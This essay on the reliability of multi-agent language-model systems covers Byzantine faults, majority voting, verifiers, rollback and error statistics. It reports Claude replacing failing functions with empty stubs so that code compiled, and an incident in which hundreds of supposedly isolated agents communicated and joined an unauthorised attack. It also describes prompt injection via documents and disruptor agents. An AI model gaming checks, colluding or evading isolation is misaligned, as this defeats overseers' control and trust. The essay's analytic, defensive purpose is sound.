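Suppose five samples all return the same wrong list of old log files. They may have misread a date in the same way by accident, or someone who wants last week's records deleted may have left a note in the folder saying those files are safe to delete. Counting matching lists can't distinguish these cases. Drawing more samples might correct an accidental misreading, but it probably wouldn't correct an error caused by the note, since the new samples would read it too.

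Engineers describe such differences with *fault models*. A fault model states what decides which components fail, what information that choice can use, and what a failed component can do. These are the common ones, roughly from mildest to most severe:

| Fault model | What picks the faulty components | Information behind the choice | What a faulty component does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Chance, separately for each component | None | Gives the wrong output |
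| Crashes | The worst case, up to f components | The whole state of the system | Stops answering |
| Common-mode faults | One shared cause, such as a design flaw | None | Often makes the same mistake as the others |
| Byzantine faults | The worst case, up to f components | The whole state of the system | Anything, including sending different messages to different recipients |
| Attacks through the input | A person who writes something the components read | Whatever that person has learned, perhaps from trials on the same model | Acts on the misleading text |

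The models for crashes and Byzantine faults allow for the worst-case choice of which components fail, but they cap the number at f. The model for random flips has no cap and relies instead on many simultaneous failures being improbable. A common-mode fault or an attack through the input can reach every copy at once, so neither assumption holds.

### How many copies each fault requires

A crashed copy stops answering but never answers wrongly. If the other copies can detect the crash, f + 1 copies survive f crashes, because at least one is still running. Often they can't distinguish a crashed copy from a slow one, so a system of n copies has to act on the answers of whichever n − f respond. Two such sets could make different decisions unless they share a member. An overlap is guaranteed only if 2(n − f) exceeds n, so n must be at least 2f + 1.

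Byzantine faults take more copies to tolerate. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains why with a commander who orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, when any one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order to attack, and the second tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent them different orders, and the first cannot tell which. He must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who received the order to retreat has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can always make two loyal lieutenants act differently.

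A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others which order he received, and all of them follow the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the two true reports outvote him. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three reports and reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues prove that 3f + 1 is the smallest number of generals that can cope with f traitors. Seven copies can therefore tolerate three crashes but only two Byzantine faults.

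Their proof assumes that a traitor can misreport what someone else said. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, the generals can cope with any number of traitors. But a signature only shows who wrote a message, and a language model can sign a false statement as easily as a true one.

The 3f + 1 count also applies only when the copies must agree among themselves. If a reliable program collects one answer from each copy, as in MAKER, no copy can send conflicting answers to different recipients. Then 2f + 1 copies are enough to outvote f wrong ones if the correct copies all give the same answer.

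An ordinary wrong answer from a language model differs from a crash because it counts as a vote. If three of five samples never arrive, the other two can still settle the step correctly, but if the three arrive with the same wrong answer, they outvote the other two. Lamport and colleagues note that designers often save money by assuming that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly", and that systems needing extremely high reliability can't rely on this. MAKER's format check and length limit turn some wrong answers into missing ones, which are much easier to tolerate, but wrong answers that are well formed still count as votes.

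### Chance rarely strikes a majority

Random errors are easier to outvote than the same number of errors placed by an opponent. In a run of a million steps with eleven samples per step, each wrong 1% of the time independently of the others, about 110,000 samples will be wrong. A majority vote can fail only if six or more of them fall on the same step, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the run is about one in 2,300. An opponent who could place the errors would need only six to ruin the run, and could use all 110,000 to spoil about 18,000 steps.

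Circuits have the same weakness. An opponent who can flip the output of a single gate will choose the last one, and redundancy earlier in the circuit can't correct the error. Theorems about adversarially placed faults therefore restrict what a faulty gate can do, or relax what the circuit has to compute.

*On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates* (Kleitman, Leighton and Ma, 1997) assumes that a faulty gate can only *short-circuit*, meaning it outputs one of its own inputs instead of the value it should compute. If the last gate takes a majority of three inputs and all three are right, a short circuit there still gives the right output. This restriction makes it possible to design circuits that work even when faults occur in the worst places.

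Kalai, Lewko and Rao, in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors*, proved a stronger result for formulas, in which no gate's output is reused. They convert any formula into one that computes the same function even if an opponent short-circuits just under a tenth of the gates on each path from an input to the output. The opponent may choose the gates after seeing the formula and its input. The proof relies on a known correspondence between formulas and conversations. In such a conversation, one person holds an input that makes the formula output 1, the other holds an input that makes it output 0, and they exchange bits until they find a position where their inputs differ. Because of this correspondence, a way of conversing that works despite corrupted messages yields a formula that works despite short circuits.

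Anna Gál and Mario Szegedy let an opponent corrupt a small constant fraction of the gates at every level of a circuit, and required the circuit to compute only a loose version of its function. Some loosening is unavoidable, because the opponent can corrupt every gate that reads certain inputs, which has the same effect as changing those inputs.

The short-circuit model has a rough counterpart in agents. A language model that must return one of several samples unchanged can choose badly, but its answer will be right if all the samples are. A model that reads the samples and writes a new answer can be wrong even when every sample is correct.

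### When every copy reads the same page

Byzantine protocols work only if at most f copies are faulty. A designer can defend that limit for computers in separate buildings by arguing that few of them will break at the same time, but this argument is much weaker for copies of one model.

Thirty-one copies of an agent are enough to tolerate ten Byzantine faults. If each copy errs independently on 5% of steps, more than ten will err on the same step about once in six million steps. Now suppose that on one step in a hundred, all the copies read a document that misleads every one of them. The average copy's error rate rises only from 5% to about 6%, but more than ten copies now fail on about 1% of steps, roughly 60,000 times as often as before. A protocol that tolerates only a minority of faulty copies can't help on those steps, because all the copies are faulty.

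Lamport and colleagues describe the same limit in hardware. A faulty sensor may deliver meaningless values, and their algorithm can then guarantee only that every processor uses the same one. They recommend separate sensors for important inputs, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The equivalent for agents would be to have copies consult different documents, which helps only if the documents don't repeat one another's mistakes.

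The misleading document may be an honest mistake, but an opponent can also write one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how harmful content can reach an agent through retrieved documents, tool descriptions or other agents, and can stay in its memory until a later session. For a group of copies, such an attack is a deliberate common-mode fault. The opponent doesn't have to break into any of the copies, which all run as intended.

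Using different models gives limited protection against misleading evidence. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added one true but misleading sentence to the evidence read by teams of three different models. They chose the cases so that half of the teams began with the wrong answer. After the models debated, 59.5% of the teams were wrong. Debate turned 23.7% of the initially correct teams wrong and corrected only 4.7% of the initially wrong ones. In every case, the sentence had already changed one model's answer, so the experiment measures whether debate repairs such damage, not how often it occurs.

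### What a flipped bit does to an agent

Memory errors in the hardware that runs a language model can also alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These errors are the closest that agents come to the faults in von Neumann's circuits. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight in each faulty run. They flipped two because the error correction in modern graphics processors repairs single flips. They ran 218 tasks from three benchmarks repeatedly, with and without these faults. More than 4,300 of the 6,814 runs contained a fault.

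Most of the damage was moderate. On smart-home commands, the model Qwen3.6-27B gave exactly the right answer 75.6% of the time without a fault and 71.4% with one. Its average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 tokens to 2,505. Across the three benchmarks, 96% of the additional tokens came from runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit.

The flips produced several kinds of fault. Some agents repeated themselves endlessly and never recovered. This resembles a crash, since the model produces nothing usable and a program can easily detect it. Other agents made malformed tool requests, and some of them recovered because they could see that the request had failed. Two Qwen models completed the task after about a quarter of these errors, and IBM's Granite 4.1 after 3.3%. In a third group of runs, the model stayed fluent and issued a valid command with the wrong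 content, such as a wrong number or an unjustified change to a payment. An observer who sees only the output can't distinguish these errors from ordinary mistakes.

The flips are random, but they don't behave like gate noise. Von Neumann's gates have a new chance of failing on each use, whereas Rubey and colleagues left the corrupted weight in place for the whole run, so every call to the model used it. If a program drew all its samples from that copy of the model, the flip would be a common-mode fault. Drawing the samples from copies on different machines should make such faults close to independent.

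A lasting fault can also have effects that averages hide. When an agent's input contained hostile instructions, random faults changed the share of successful attacks by at most 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Rubey and colleagues then picked one fault that had let an attack through and kept it in place for the entire benchmark. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, while the agent did its ordinary work about as well as before. Because they picked a fault that had already caused a failure, the result shows a possible effect of a fault rather than a typical one.

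### Can a group of agents agree?

The theorem about generals assumes that every loyal general carries out the algorithm correctly, but uncorrupted agents may still fail to do this. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of them. In each round, the agents sent everyone a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

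Groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a Qwen3 model, with no disruptive member, reached a valid agreement in 41.6% of 600 runs:

| Condition, with no disruptive agent | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible disruptors | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt doesn't mention them | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

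An ordinary program could solve this version of the game in one round, because every agent sees all the proposals and could adopt the lowest. The agents failed because they improvised instead of following a fixed rule. Larger groups did worse, unlike larger groups of independent voters in Condorcet's jury theorem.

Berdoz and colleagues then took eight copies of Qwen3-14B and added one to four agents instructed to prevent agreement. Agreement collapsed with even one disruptive agent. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. The eight honest agents always had enough votes to stop the game on their own, so the disruptors succeeded by influencing what the honest agents proposed and how they voted.

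The disruptors were more limited than Byzantine faults, since they had to send everyone the same message. The experiment tested only two small models from one family and one disruption strategy, with 25 runs per setting. Stronger models would probably do better. But the results show that having enough honest agents isn't sufficient for a proof about Byzantine generals to apply to language-model agents. A designer could let a program run the agreement protocol and use the agents only to supply the initial proposals.

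### Filtering out bad agents

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores the other agents' answers, discards up to F of the lowest-scoring ones, and revises its own answer using the rest. The paper distinguishes *faulty* agents, which follow this procedure but make mistakes, from *adversarial* agents, which don't follow it. Both count as Byzantine because the other agents can't tell them apart. The method assumes that no reliable agent is connected to more than F Byzantine ones.

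The experiments compared the new method with an earlier one in which agents report their own confidence. The main experiments used groups of seven, with four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 100 competition mathematics problems, with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% under the earlier method, but only to 78% under the new one. An adversary can easily inflate a rating it gives itself, and the new method removes that opportunity.

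The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the Byzantine generals theorem. It ensures only that the answers an agent keeps score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Whether those answers are right depends on how well the agent judges them. Lee, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard the correct answers and keep its own mistake.

The assumption about the number of bad agents is also hard to satisfy. The guarantee allows at most F bad agents, and F was 3, which covers the two weak agents and the adversary. But the strong agents also missed about a fifth of the mathematics problems. When several of them missed the same problem, more than three agents were wrong and the guarantee no longer applied.

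In another of their tests, discussion with adversaries made agents less accurate. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem in a set of competition mathematics when they worked alone. After six rounds of exchanging answers with three adversaries, the four were right 93% of the time under the new method and 10% under the old one. A majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, because four of the seven were always correct.

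Agents that join an attack can also push the number of faulty copies past the cap. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation joined the same unauthorised attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These agents had found a way to communicate, so the incident shows joint deviation rather than separate samples making the same error. Still, the share that joined, about 58%, is well above the one-third limit for Byzantine protocols without signatures.

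### Which model to assume

Most of the errors measured so far were not caused by an adversary, and a random model with shared causes describes them well. Occasional slips on easy steps resemble random flips. Calls that time out or break the required format resemble crashes once a program has discarded them. Misread wording, hard steps and corrupted weights are common-mode faults, in which one cause can make several calls fail together. The main advantage of the random model is that a designer can estimate its parameters by counting how often calls fail together.

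Assuming the worst about every error would also require many messages. The original algorithm for the generals needs up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages to distribute one order among n generals with f traitors. That is 120 messages for seven generals with two traitors, and about two quadrillion for 31 with ten. Lamport and colleagues expected that others could reduce these numbers, but that many messages would still be needed. If every copy may fail at once, no number of copies is enough, so a designer can't use the worst-case model to calculate how many are needed.

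The argument for assuming the worst is that a wrong output from a language model can be much more harmful than a flipped bit. It may contain a fluent argument that persuades the next agent, as when false claims spread through groups of agents in discussion. An honest but mistaken agent can then do as much harm to the others as a Byzantine one. Measured error rates are also a poor guide to how often an opponent will cause errors. Suppose an agent reads 100 outside web pages in a run, and one page in 10,000 contains hostile text. If the pages are random, about 1% of runs include a hostile page, but an opponent who knows one page that the agent reads on every run can put hostile text there and reach every run.

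The right assumption therefore depends on where a step gets its input. MAKER's puzzle uses no outside input, so random errors with shared causes are a reasonable model for it. Office agents handle customer emails and contracts from people who may want a particular outcome. For steps that read such text, a designer should assume that if one copy is misled, all of them are, and count their unanimous vote as a single vote.

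## Can checking the work do what voting cannot?

A vote on which log files to delete fails when most of the samples misread a date in the same way. A short program that compares each file's modification date with the cutoff would reject every list with that mistake, and the agent could keep trying until a list passed. The best reply to the objections against voting is that reliability can come from testing outputs, which doesn't require the samples to be independent. The program is a *verifier*, which is anything that accepts or rejects an output without counting votes. A compiler, another model or a person can also be a verifier.

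If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, at least one of N samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, a hundred samples contain a right answer 99.4% of the time, although a vote among them would probably pick a wrong one. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that a perfect selector eventually succeeds on every question that the model has any chance of answering correctly, even if the right answer is not the most common one.

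### How a check changes the odds

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let a be the probability that a verifier accepts a right answer, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, a is 95% and b is 5%. Of 1,000 samples, 400 are right and 600 are wrong. The verifier accepts 380 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, so 92.7% of the accepted answers are right.

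The odds of correctness, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, have risen from 0.67 to 12.7. That is a factor of 19, which is a/b. In general,

odds after the check = odds before × a/b.

A second verifier with the same a and b, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, multiplies the odds by 19 again, leaving 361 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones, or 99.6% right. Running the first test again changes nothing, because it accepts the same 30 wrong answers. A different test that misses some of the same errors falls in between. If it accepts half of those 30, accuracy rises only to 96%.

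*Odds Law* builds its threshold theorem on this formula, using a/b to measure a verifier's quality. If a/b is above 1, enough independent checks can reach any desired reliability, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the target. At a ratio of 19, eight independent checks would reduce the error rate of the model that is right 40% of the time to below one in a billion. If a/b equals 1, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so more checks don't help. Checking can therefore work for models that are wrong more than half the time, which a majority vote can't fix. It still requires independence, in this case between the checks.

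Errors that all the samples share still matter. Suppose that on one step in a thousand, every sample is wrong. A perfect verifier rejects them all, so the run stops and a person can look at the step. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers will eventually accept one, with a 9.6% chance of doing so within ten attempts and a 63% chance within a hundred, so a designer should limit the attempts. A million-step run would have about a thousand steps where every sample is wrong. With a limit of ten attempts, the verifier would accept a wrong answer on about 96 of them and reject every attempt on the other 904, while a vote would accept a wrong answer on all thousand.

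### The price of checking a long run

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* calculates what checking costs. Let a model call cost 1 and a check cost c, and let e be the per-step error rate. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the agent retries until it accepts, a run of s steps costs on average

s(1 + c)/(1 − e)

and contains no errors. The logarithm in the cost of voting is gone, so a run twice as long costs exactly twice as much. At MAKER's error rate of 0.22%, the run would need about 1.002 model calls and as many checks per step, instead of just over three samples.

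If the verifier is imperfect, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong is

q = eb / ((1 − e)a + eb),

and the run contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s. Take an e of 4.9%, an a of 95% and a b of 1%. One accepted answer in about 1,800 is then wrong, and a 1,000-step run contains an error 42% of the time. Two independent checks per step reduce this to 0.6%. But the number of checks per step has to grow with the logarithm of the run's length, so imperfect checking brings back the cost that perfect checking removed.

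An agent can also check less often. It verifies its work every k steps and, if the check fails, goes back to the last accepted state, or *checkpoint*, and redoes the whole stretch. A stretch succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k, and each attempt costs k + c, so the average cost of the run is

(s/k)(k + c)/(1 − e)^k.

Frequent checks are expensive in themselves, while rare checks mean redoing more work. When e is small, the cheapest interval is about √(c/e). The formula gives these costs for 16 steps, with e at 4.9% and a check that costs as much as a model call:

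| Steps between checks | Average cost, in model calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 38.0 |

The paper also proves a version of the formula that doesn't assume independent errors. If the chance of an error at each step stays between two bounds, regardless of what happened before and how many attempts have failed, the cost lies between the formula's values at those bounds. The upper bound only has to be below 1, which is much easier to satisfy than the small bound that the threshold theorems need. A step that the model always gets wrong would still violate it.

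The paper tested these predictions on GPT-6 Astra, using the 16-step arithmetic task from its voting experiment. Without checks, 51 of 100 runs ended correctly, close to the forecast of 44.8%. In a separate test on 100 new problems, rollback every four steps succeeded 99 times. It used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per run, exactly as forecast.

These results depend on a verifier that was an ordinary program. For each stretch, the program combined the known constants of all the steps into one multiplication and one addition, then calculated the correct number. It never made a mistake because it could do the task without the model. The experiment therefore supports the cost formula when the check is perfect, but most of an agent's work has no such check.

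A test closer to ordinary work used chains of 16 mathematics problems, each depending on the previous answer. Solving one problem at a time, with an accept-or-reject check after each, gave the right final answer in all 70 chains. Solving the whole chain in a single call gave the right answer in 65. The difference could be due to chance, and the two methods also divided the work differently, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

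### Treating errors as gaps

Error-correcting codes let a receiver reconstruct a damaged message. A missing digit is easier to repair than a changed one because the receiver knows where the damage is. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, apply this idea to groups of agents. They divide a task into many small claims, such as "this step of the proof is valid". One agent judges each claim, and verifiers test small groups of claims together. An agent may return no verdict, a verifier may time out, or a message may get lost. The paper treats all three failures like missing digits, which the remaining verdicts may be able to fill in.

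Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step 3. The agents judging steps 3 and 4 return no verdict, and one of the three verifiers times out. Suppose one of the remaining verifiers tests steps 2 and 4 together, and the other tests steps 1, 2 and 3. The first test passes, so step 4 must be right. The second fails, and the agents have already confirmed steps 1 and 2, so the mistake must be in step 3. A passing test confirms every step it covers, but a failing test identifies the wrong step only if the others are known to be right.

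A simpler type of check shows how many gaps a large network can fill. Suppose each check reports whether the number of true claims in a group of six is odd or even, and each claim belongs to three groups. A check can fill in one claim if it knows the other five. Let g be the share of claims on which the agents return no verdict, and x the share of messages from claims to checks that are still missing. A message stays missing if the agent gave no verdict and neither of the claim's other two checks can supply one, so after another round

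x' = g(1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

If g is 40%, x falls to zero after enough rounds and the network resolves almost every claim. If g is 45%, x stops falling near 36%, and about 32% of the claims stay unresolved. The threshold between these outcomes is about 43%. The equation for x is standard for one family of error-correcting codes, and Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik extend it to tests, proof checkers and other verifiers that may fail to answer.

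Smaller networks can get stuck below the threshold. If two missing claims belong to exactly the same groups, no check can separate them, however many rounds the agents run. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that adding suitable extra checks removes such small clusters.

The method requires *sound* checks, meaning that a verifier may fail to answer but must never certify a wrong value. If the slip had been in step 1 and the agent judging that step had approved it, the failing test would have led the network to identify step 3 as the error, even though step 3 was right. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik leave confident wrong verdicts and correlated failures out of their theory. They also define a claim as correct if it meets the system's own standard, so faulty code that passes an incomplete set of tests counts as correct.

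*Odds Law* allows wrong approvals, as long as each check adds independent evidence. The model based on codes allows none, but it tolerates many missing verdicts and uses the verdict on one claim to settle another. A formal proof checker comes close to making no wrong approvals, but a language model acting as a judge doesn't, so *Odds Law* describes the language model better. However, several such judges are unlikely to be independent, as *Odds Law* requires.

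### Auditing the reasoning or counting the votes

A verifier that selects among existing samples can only help if one of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, the majority answer of 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. It appeared in 43% of the cases that the vote got wrong, so even a perfect verifier of this kind could not have corrected the other 57%.

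The gap can be much larger after agents have discussed a problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over three rounds. The gap was largest for Ministral-3-8B on 100 mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. At least one copy had the right answer 53.0% of the time, but a plurality vote was right only 20.7% of the time, a difference of 32.3 percentage points. The other five combinations of model and question set had gaps of 5.7 to 24.3 points.

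Discussion probably caused much of the largest gap. Copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' reasoning. When the copies revised their answers without seeing one another's, the vote was right 48.3% of the time. The gaps on multiple-choice questions also overstate what the models knew, since ten varied guesses often include the right option.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested how much of this lost accuracy a model can recover by examining the reasoning. Their system, AgentAuditor, merges matching steps from several agents into a tree. Where the tree splits, a model compares the next few steps of each branch and chooses one. Yang and colleagues trained this model on examples with known answers, so that it would learn to judge the evidence and ignore how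 many agents supported a branch. These are the average accuracies on four question sets, for agents working in four different multi-agent systems:

| Multi-agent system | Majority vote | Model judges whole answers | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 56.3% | 55.9% | 59.9% |
| DyLan | 56.0% | 55.5% | 59.4% |
| GPTSwarm | 56.7% | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| AgentPrune | 56.1% | 56.2% | 58.8% |

Asking a model to judge whole answers was no better than voting, but comparing the branches gained about 3.2 points on average. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, a vote always failed, while AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems. The overall gain is much smaller because these cases are only some of the questions, and an auditor can also overturn a correct majority. All the models were small, with 3 to 8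 billion parameters.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of its main code from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is his first-hand account. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project's success.

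The work took 11 days, cost about $165,000 in model calls at list prices, and used up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and no step involved a vote.

Errors occurred throughout. After Claude had written the code and reorganised it into separate packages, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude divided among themselves and fixed. They then worked through Bun's existing tests. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were failing. Sumner merged the new code when every test passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. On one Linux system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks.

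Sumner didn't try the project without tests or without reviewers, so nobody can calculate exactly what each contributed. But the code behind those 972 failures had already passed the compiler and two reviewers, so the tests caught errors that those checks had missed. The failing files were almost a quarter of the test suite, though many may have failed for the same reason. Claude also knew from the error messages where to look, which agents in the earlier studies of recovery often didn't.

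The tests could do this because they were written in TypeScript and ran unchanged on both versions of Bun. Before Claude wrote any Rust, they already described how Bun should behave, so a mistake in the translation couldn't also change the tests.

Weaker checks were easier to satisfy with bad work. When Sumner told Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and changing the instructions, so the project doesn't show that agents could have done the work unsupervised.

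The finished code still contained errors. By July, Sumner knew of 19 that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. One came from an instruction that Rust removes from release builds, so the program worked in debugging but failed in normal use. Another was a temporary value that Claude never replaced, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Two reviewers and the entire test suite had missed both errors. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, though that release had presumably passed the same tests.

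Sumner reports that the command-line tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. The software developer Willison (2026) examined his own copy and found a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports Sumner's account.

### When the check shares the mistake

The formula for the odds assumes that a verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, b. But a verifier may be most likely to accept the mistakes that the agent tends to make. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates the consequences for nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. Each agent usually errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, but in 10% of cases a shared failure, such as a bad source, raises every agent's error rate to 80%.

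The majority is then wrong in 11.57% of cases. A verifier that always has a 2% error rate would reduce this to 2% by checking every verdict. If the verifier relies on the same bad source and is always wrong during shared failures, the error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.80%, which is slightly worse than the vote alone.

Shared failures also affect which votes a designer should check first. Suppose the verifier has a 2% error rate and can check only about a quarter of the cases. Checking the closest votes reduces the error rate to 7.93%, while checking at random reduces it to 9.06%. But if a shared failure raises the agents' error rate to 90%, they often agree on the wrong answer, and 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. Checking the closest votes then leaves a 9.98% error rate, while checking the votes where a check is expected to help most, starting with the unanimous ones, leaves 6.73%.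 Krishnamaneni calculated these figures from assumed error rates, so a designer would have to measure the rates for real agents.

A test can also encode the wrong specification. Suppose the administrator wants to delete the log files from before the server move, but someone writes the test from the ambiguous request, so it accepts only lists of files older than 30 days. The test accepts the wrong list and rejects the right one every time, so a/b is zero. Reversing its verdicts would make it useful, but only someone who already knew what the administrator meant would know to do that. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working fixes in the same way.

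Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, separates two ways verification can fail. The verifier may not have run properly on the right version of the work, or it may have run properly but be unable to tell acceptable work from unacceptable work. Sumner ruled out one version of the first problem by confirming that the tests were running and not skipped. The 19 later bugs were examples of the second problem.

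### Actions that can't be undone

Rollback can't reverse actions such as a sent email, and saved copies may be lost too. Jarmak describes an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data. A warning in the prompt doesn't remove that danger, so the recovery data has to be stored where the agent can't reach it.

Retrying can cause harm too. Suppose an agent makes a payment and crashes before recording it. Its replacement finds no record and pays again. Jarmak's remedy is to save an identifier before the payment and reuse it on every retry, so the payment service can recognise the request and return the earlier result. This works only if the service supports such identifiers.

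An irreversible action has to be checked before it is taken, and every wrong approval is final. If an agent gets 4.9% of payments wrong, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, about one completed payment in 1,800 will be wrong. A second, independent check with the same acceptance rates would reduce that to about one in 175,000.

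## What does a long run without errors prove?

MAKER could not repair a mistake, so its run of 1,048,575 correct steps depended on never losing a vote. Meyerson and colleagues report one such run. A reader could conclude that the system completed this run, that it would usually complete another of the same kind, or that it could complete a run of any length if each step had enough votes. A short program can check the first conclusion by replaying the moves, but the other two need more evidence. A threshold theorem asserts only the third, and Meyerson and colleagues claim something close to it when they write that MAKER, "in principle, scales far beyond this level".

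### One success in one attempt

If all we know about a system is that its only run succeeded, the usual 95% standard lets us rule out only success rates below 5%, because a system that completes 5% of its runs would succeed on a single run one time in twenty. Showing by repetition alone that a system completes at least 95% of its runs takes 59 successful runs in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Meyerson and colleagues projected a cost of $3,500 for a run with gpt-4.1-mini, so 59 runs would cost about $200,000.

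Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate an average instead of a bound. If an observer starts with no idea of the success rate and sees n successes in n trials, the expected chance of success on the next trial is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

The formula gives a two-thirds probability that the next attempt will succeed after one success, and 92% after ten. It has been used to ask how far a software company can trust a development method that has always worked.

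A second run of MAKER on the same puzzle would be unusually easy to predict. The strategy fixes every move, so the model would get the same million positions in the same order, and only the random sampling would differ. The first run is therefore good evidence that this puzzle has no step that the model nearly always gets wrong. If 90% of samples on some step agreed on a wrong answer, the right answer would reach a three-vote lead first only about once in 730 attempts. If 60% agreed on a wrong answer, the right answer would get there first 23% of the time. A second run would probably succeed, unless the puzzle has a few steps where the right answer and a wrong one are nearly tied.

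The same reasoning doesn't apply to a larger puzzle. Every position of a 30-disk puzzle includes disks that the 20-disk puzzle lacks, so none of its prompts would have appeared in the first run.

### The rule of three

To extend the result to new steps, suppose that each step has the same probability p of ending with the wrong answer after the vote. A run of n steps then contains no error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3. An error-free run of n steps therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

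A run of 1,048,575 steps without errors puts an upper bound on the error rate of about 2.9 in a million. A system with that error rate would make about 2,900 errors in a billion steps. The voting formula predicts a rate of about one in 93 million, so the run confirms the formula only to within a factor of about 270. Confirming the predicted rate by counting errors would take about 270 error-free runs of this length.

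Littlewood and Strigini derive a similar result for time. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer has no earlier reason to trust or distrust it, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run without errors has an even chance of running as long again without one. For MAKER's million error-free steps, the same reasoning gives a 50% chance of another million without an error and about a 0.1% chance of another billion.

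Both calculations assume that later steps resemble those already run. MAKER's votes show that even the first million steps weren't alike. If every step had an error rate of 0.22%, about 46 steps should have remained undecided after five votes, and probably none after seven. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, although the chance that any step would remain undecided after 17 would have been about four in a trillion.

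One step that hard in a million suggests about a thousand in a billion, although a single example is also compatible with anything from about 25 to 5,600. Suppose half the samples on each of these steps are right and the rest divide equally between two wrong answers, as roughly happened at step 10,241. Using the average error rate, the voting formula gives a required lead of four votes for a billion steps. With that lead, the right answer would lose on about 60 to 110 of the thousand hard steps. A 95% chance of a perfect run would require a lead of 15 or 16.

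The required lead would still grow only with the logarithm of the run's length, but the hardest steps would determine how fast it grows. For a run a thousand times longer, the lead would have to increase by about ten votes, rather than the 1.1 calculated from the average error rate.

### Steps that voting can't fix

A larger lead can rescue a step like 10,241, but not a step whose most common answer is wrong. Suppose that one step in a million is of this kind, with 60% of samples agreeing on a wrong answer and 40% giving the right one, and that all other steps have MAKER's estimated error rate. These are the chances of a perfect million-step run:

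| Required lead | Ordinary errors only | With one misleading step per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 44% |
| 4 | 99.998% | 42% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 38% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 36% |
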